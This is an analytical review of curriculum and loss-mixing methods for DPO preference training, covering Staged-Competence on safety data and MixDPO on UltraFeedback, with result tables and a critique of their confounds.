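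Kumar and colleagues first combined 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, since the label only marks the safer of two answers. In HH, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, since annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. They kept only the 10,931 pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and trained on about 7,400 of them. Wrong labels should therefore explain less of the difficulty in this dataset than in UltraFeedback.

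Their measure of hardness differs from the four described earlier. They let the untrained model answer each prompt and use a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, to compare its answer with the two in the pair:

margin = similarity to the chosen answer − similarity to the rejected answer

If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.7, the margin is −0.4 and the pair is hard. This margin depends on the model, but unlike the implicit margin, it doesn't require preference training.

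The experiment covered versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. Kumar and colleagues trained each of them with LoRA, β = 0.1 and three seeds, using five methods:

- ordinary DPO, in random order
- Sequential, which sorts the pairs from easy to hard
- Sqrt-Competence, which draws random batches from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually grows to include the rest
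- Curri-DPO, with three stages and a new reference after each
- Staged-Competence, their own method, which adds the growing pool to each stage of Curri-DPO

The safety data don't have four ranked answers per prompt, so the Curri-DPO stages here are thirds of the data, divided by difficulty. Every method was trained for the same number of steps, except Staged-Competence on Yi, which was trained for fewer because longer training lowered the quality of its answers.

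GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful answers, averaged over these benchmarks. The second is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
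| Before preference training | 92.2% / – | 88.7% / – | 73.9% / – |
| DPO | 22.2% / 88.9% | 38.1% / 86.1% | 10.3% / 83.6% |
| Sequential | 16.5% / 88.6% | 34.5% / 86.3% | 7.0% / 84.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 18.3% / 89.0% | 18.8% / 86.0% | 4.6% / 83.5% |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% / 90.6% | 34.1% / 89.2% | 4.8% / 84.5% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% / 90.0% | 13.3% / 88.8% | 2.6% / 85.3% |

Only the comparison between DPO and Sequential isolates the effect of order, because both use the same pairs, number of steps and fixed reference. Sorting lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 to 6 points on each model. On Qwen, DPO's results varied by 5 to 10 points between seeds on each benchmark, so the difference there could be chance. On Llama and Yi, the difference was mostly larger than the variation between seeds. Sorting therefore seems to have helped a little. Kumar and colleagues didn't try a hard-to-easy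 run, which might have shown whether starting with the easy pairs is what matters.

Curri-DPO's rate of harmful answers was 4 to 6 points lower than ordinary DPO's, about the same improvement as from sorting alone. Replacing the reference had a clearer effect on rankings. Curri-DPO's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs was 0.9 to 3.1 points higher than DPO's, while Sequential's was within 0.5 points of DPO's. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' view that DPO stops learning from many pairs too early, since each new reference raises the pairs' weights in training again. None of the five methods replaces the reference between stages of randomly chosen pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether Curri-DPO needed its easy-to-hard order.

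### A growing pool also leaves out hard pairs

The growing pool produced the largest gains, especially on Qwen. After a fraction s of the training steps, the pool contains roughly the easiest fraction √s of the pairs, so it holds about half of them a quarter of the way through training and about 71% at the halfway point.

Kumar and colleagues describe this as giving the model time to absorb each level of difficulty. But it also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let d be a pair's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool at s = d², and from then on each draw picks it 1/√s times as often as a draw from the full data would. Adding this up over the rest of training gives

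expected number of appearances = 2 · (1 − d) · number of epochs

as long as every pair in the pool has the same chance of being drawn. Over five epochs, the easiest pairs appear about ten times, a pair in the middle five times, and a pair in the hardest tenth only once in every two runs on average. The schedule therefore leaves out many of the hardest pairs, much as Selective DPO does on purpose. In Staged-Competence, the same happens within each third of the data.

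The drop in Qwen's harmful answers from 38.1% to 18.8% could come from repeating easy pairs, missing hard ones or the order of the pairs. One could separate these effects by repeating every pair as often as the growing pool does, but in random order.

A similar doubt applies to the jumps in Staged-Competence's training curves. The difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected test answers rose sharply at each change of stage and ended about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary DPO. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to the new level of difficulty, but the reference model changes at the same time. This resets every pair's weight to 0.5, which should speed up learning even if the new pairs are no harder.

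Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3.0 points below DPO on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, which would be unsurprising if its models moved further from their starting point. It was also safer against attacks designed to get around refusals, which succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% for DPO. In single runs with Qwen3 models of three sizes, the reduction in harmful answers relative to DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. DPO had already left the smallest model with few harmful answers, so there was little room for improvement. The small gain therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the curriculum mainly protects models from pairs beyond their capacity, even though the smallest model might then be expected to benefit most.

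These results provide little evidence about chat quality, because Kumar and colleagues measured harmful answers, refusals and test scores, but not answer length or win rates, whether raw or length-controlled.

### MixDPO: a different loss for the hard pairs

Pang and colleagues developed MixDPO, which combines a curriculum with a change of loss. It sorts the pairs by score gap, from largest to smallest, and trains on most of them with ordinary DPO. For pairs with a gap below 0.5, it drops the rejected answer and continues supervised fine-tuning on the chosen one:

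- gap of at least 0.5: −log σ(u)
- gap below 0.5: −(1/T) · Σ log π(token), over the T tokens of the chosen answer

The second loss only raises the probability of the chosen answer, so on these pairs it avoids likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. It also doesn't depend much on which answer the judge preferred. If two answers have ratings of 8.0 and 7.9, either one is a reasonable example to imitate, but DPO would train the model to avoid the second.

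Pair A, with its ratings of 9 and 4, would come early in this curriculum and be used for DPO training, although it ranged from middling to very hard on the other three measures of hardness.

Pang and colleagues based the method on a test in which they trained Llama-3-8B separately on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model learned more slowly from pairs with smaller score gaps, and its length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps shrank. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the decline. Because each model was trained on only one kind of pair, the test supports treating small-gap pairs differently, but it doesn't show that they should come last.

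They also trained on 2,000 pairs whose two answers had identical scores, so the label carried no information about quality. On Llama, the LC win rate fell from 3.7% before preference training to 2.7% with highly rated answers and 2.9% with poorly rated ones. On Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. The Mistral model can therefore make small gains even when the labels are uninformative.

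### MixDPO's win rates

The main experiments used all of UltraFeedback, with 7,387 pairs below the threshold. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell shows the length-controlled (LC) win rate, then the raw win rate.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, SFT | Mistral-7B, SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 3.7% / 10.2% | 2.4% / 1.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% / 16.8% | 5.1% / 4.7% |
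| R-DPO | 6.9% / 11.1% | 6.0% / 4.6% |
| SimPO | 6.8% / 14.0% | 4.3% / 5.5% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% / 30.4% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% / 36.7% | 7.7% / 6.7% |

MixDPO leads in every column, by 5.0 LC points over DPO on Llama and 2.5 on Mistral. It also had the highest LC win rate with Qwen-2.5-7B (3.5%, against 2.4% for DPO) and with Llama trained on the smaller Argilla set (9.2%, against 2.9%). Pang and colleagues claim consistent gains on three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard, Llama trained with MixDPO won only 16.6% of comparisons, against 20.4% with DPO.

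The baselines make the size of the gain hard to judge. Pang and colleagues trained MixDPO themselves after trying several learning rates, but for DPO, R-DPO and SimPO they evaluated models that Meng and colleagues had released. They don't report results over several seeds. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the released DPO model for Llama had a raw win rate of 15.5% and an LC win rate of 18.2%. With GPT-4.1, the raw rate is similar but the LC rate is about half as high. Either the new answers were longer or the two judges treat length differently, and the mean lengths that could show which is right are missing.

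Two of the standard errors that Pang and colleagues list also do not fit their win rates. A win rate p on 805 prompts has a standard error of at most about √(p(1 − p)/805), and the stated error matches this formula almost exactly for 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions are the two Llama models with the highest raw win rates. Selective DPO's win rate of 30.4% should have a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, but the paper gives 1.8. MixDPO's 36.7% should have a standard error of about 1.7 points, but the paper gives 0.9, which would fit a win rate of about 7%. Several other versions of MixDPO had raw win rates between 25 and 30%, so the mistake may be in the standard errors rather than the win rates, but the 36.7% needs checking.

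### Separating the order from the change of loss

Pang and colleagues report that DPO gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 with sorted data than with randomly ordered data. This is the right comparison for testing the effect of order, provided both models had the same training settings. However, they used a cosine schedule and one pass through UltraFeedback, so the sorted run may have done better because it trained on the smallest-gap pairs when the learning rate was almost zero. They report no run from hard to easy, which could help rule this out. MixDPO never replaces its reference model, so a change of reference model can't explain the result.

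A comparison of three models was designed to isolate the effect of changing the loss. All three began with DPO on the sorted easy pairs. The first then continued with DPO on the hard pairs, the second stopped there, and the third switched to supervised fine-tuning on the hard pairs. The results appear only in a chart. According to the text, fine-tuning on the hard pairs raised the LC win rate noticeably compared with dropping them, without lowering the raw win rate much.

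If so, nearly all of MixDPO's 20-point lead over DPO in raw win rate must come from the first phase, which uses ordinary DPO on sorted pairs, rather than from fine-tuning. The lead could be due to the order of the pairs, the absence of hard pairs or the different training settings.

The learning rate also matters in the second phase. The 7,387 hard pairs make up about 12% of UltraFeedback, and the last 12% of a cosine schedule accounts for only about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Fine-tuning at that rate would hardly change the model. If the schedule restarted for the second phase, the fine-tuned model received much more training than the one that stopped after the first. Pang and colleagues don't say whether they restarted it.

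Raising the threshold sends more pairs to supervised fine-tuning. For the Llama model, this made the results much worse:

| Fine-tune on pairs with a gap below | Number of pairs | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With half of the pairs in the second phase, the LC win rate was almost back to its value before preference training, and the raw win rate was far below it. UltraFeedback's chosen answers don't seem to be good examples to imitate on their own. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on all of them and skipped DPO, the LC win rate fell to 0.3% and the raw rate to 1.7%. A model they trained on every pair with DPO plus a fine-tuning term reached 4.3% and 8.5%, well below plain DPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore helps in this setting only in small amounts,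 if at all.

To test whether it matters which pairs get supervised fine-tuning, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the second-hardest tenth, using DPO on the hardest pairs and supervised fine-tuning on the slightly easier ones. The LC win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7% and the raw rate from 36.7% to 30.3%. They present this as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the scores, because the result is still close to the baselines. But changing how a fifth of the data was treated removed the whole LC gain over DPO, so the method looks quite sensitive to such errors.

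The result may be better evidence for MixDPO's main idea than for its robustness. The model did worse when it learned from the hardest pairs through DPO, even though the amount of data and the share used for fine-tuning stayed the same. But this was only one run, and the exchange also changed the order slightly.

Pang and colleagues also ranked the pairs by other measures of difficulty. MixDPO's LC win rate on Llama was 7.1% when they used the gap in a reward model's scores and 8.8% when they used the distance between the two answers' sentence vectors. Both are well below the 14.4% for the original ratings, but these runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison is weak evidence about which measure is best.

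Keeping the hard pairs may help in mathematics, where Selective DPO had done badly in Gao and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 38.5% before preference training, 30.5% after DPO, 28.5% after Selective DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test had only 200 questions, so the eight-point difference between DPO and MixDPO could be partly chance.

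### Do easy pairs teach length first?

If judges give longer answers higher ratings, pairs with a large score gap will also tend to have a large length gap. Suppose the rating difference is the true difference in quality plus 0.01 for every extra token. If quality differences have a standard deviation of 1 and length differences one of 100 tokens, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

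expected length difference = 50 tokens · score gap

The chosen answer is on average 200 tokens longer than the rejected one in pairs with a gap of 4, but only 25 tokens longer in pairs with a gap of 0.5. A curriculum that starts with the largest gaps would begin with the most length-confounded part of the data. Curri-DPO would have the same problem, since its first stage pairs each prompt's best answer with its worst.

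With a fixed reference, later pairs could correct some of the bias towards longer answers learned from earlier ones. Among pairs with a small gap, the shorter answer wins nearly as often as the longer one, so an implicit reward that favours length predicts their labels badly. Two common choices weaken this correction. A cosine schedule gives the later pairs a low learning rate. Replacing the reference after the first stage means the new reference already favours longer answers, so DPO no longer counts them as a departure from it.

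It is unknown whether this happens in practice. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues compare the length gaps of easy and hard pairs. Gao and colleagues compared them for pairs sorted by validation loss and found a large overlap, but that is weak evidence about score gaps, which depend directly on the judge's preferences. In the safety data, the confound could even be reversed, because many of the chosen answers are probably refusals, which are often short.

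Pang and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning phase counteracts overly long answers, and they cite the higher LC win rates as evidence. This is plausible, since fine-tuning pulls the model's answers towards the length of the chosen ones, regardless of how much longer those are than the rejected ones. But better answers of the same length can also raise the LC win rate. On Llama, MixDPO's raw win rate is 22 points above its LC win rate, compared with 7 points for DPO. If the 36.7% is correct, MixDPO's answers were probably much longer. On Mistral, the raw rate is a point below the LC rate, which gives no sign of unusually long answers.
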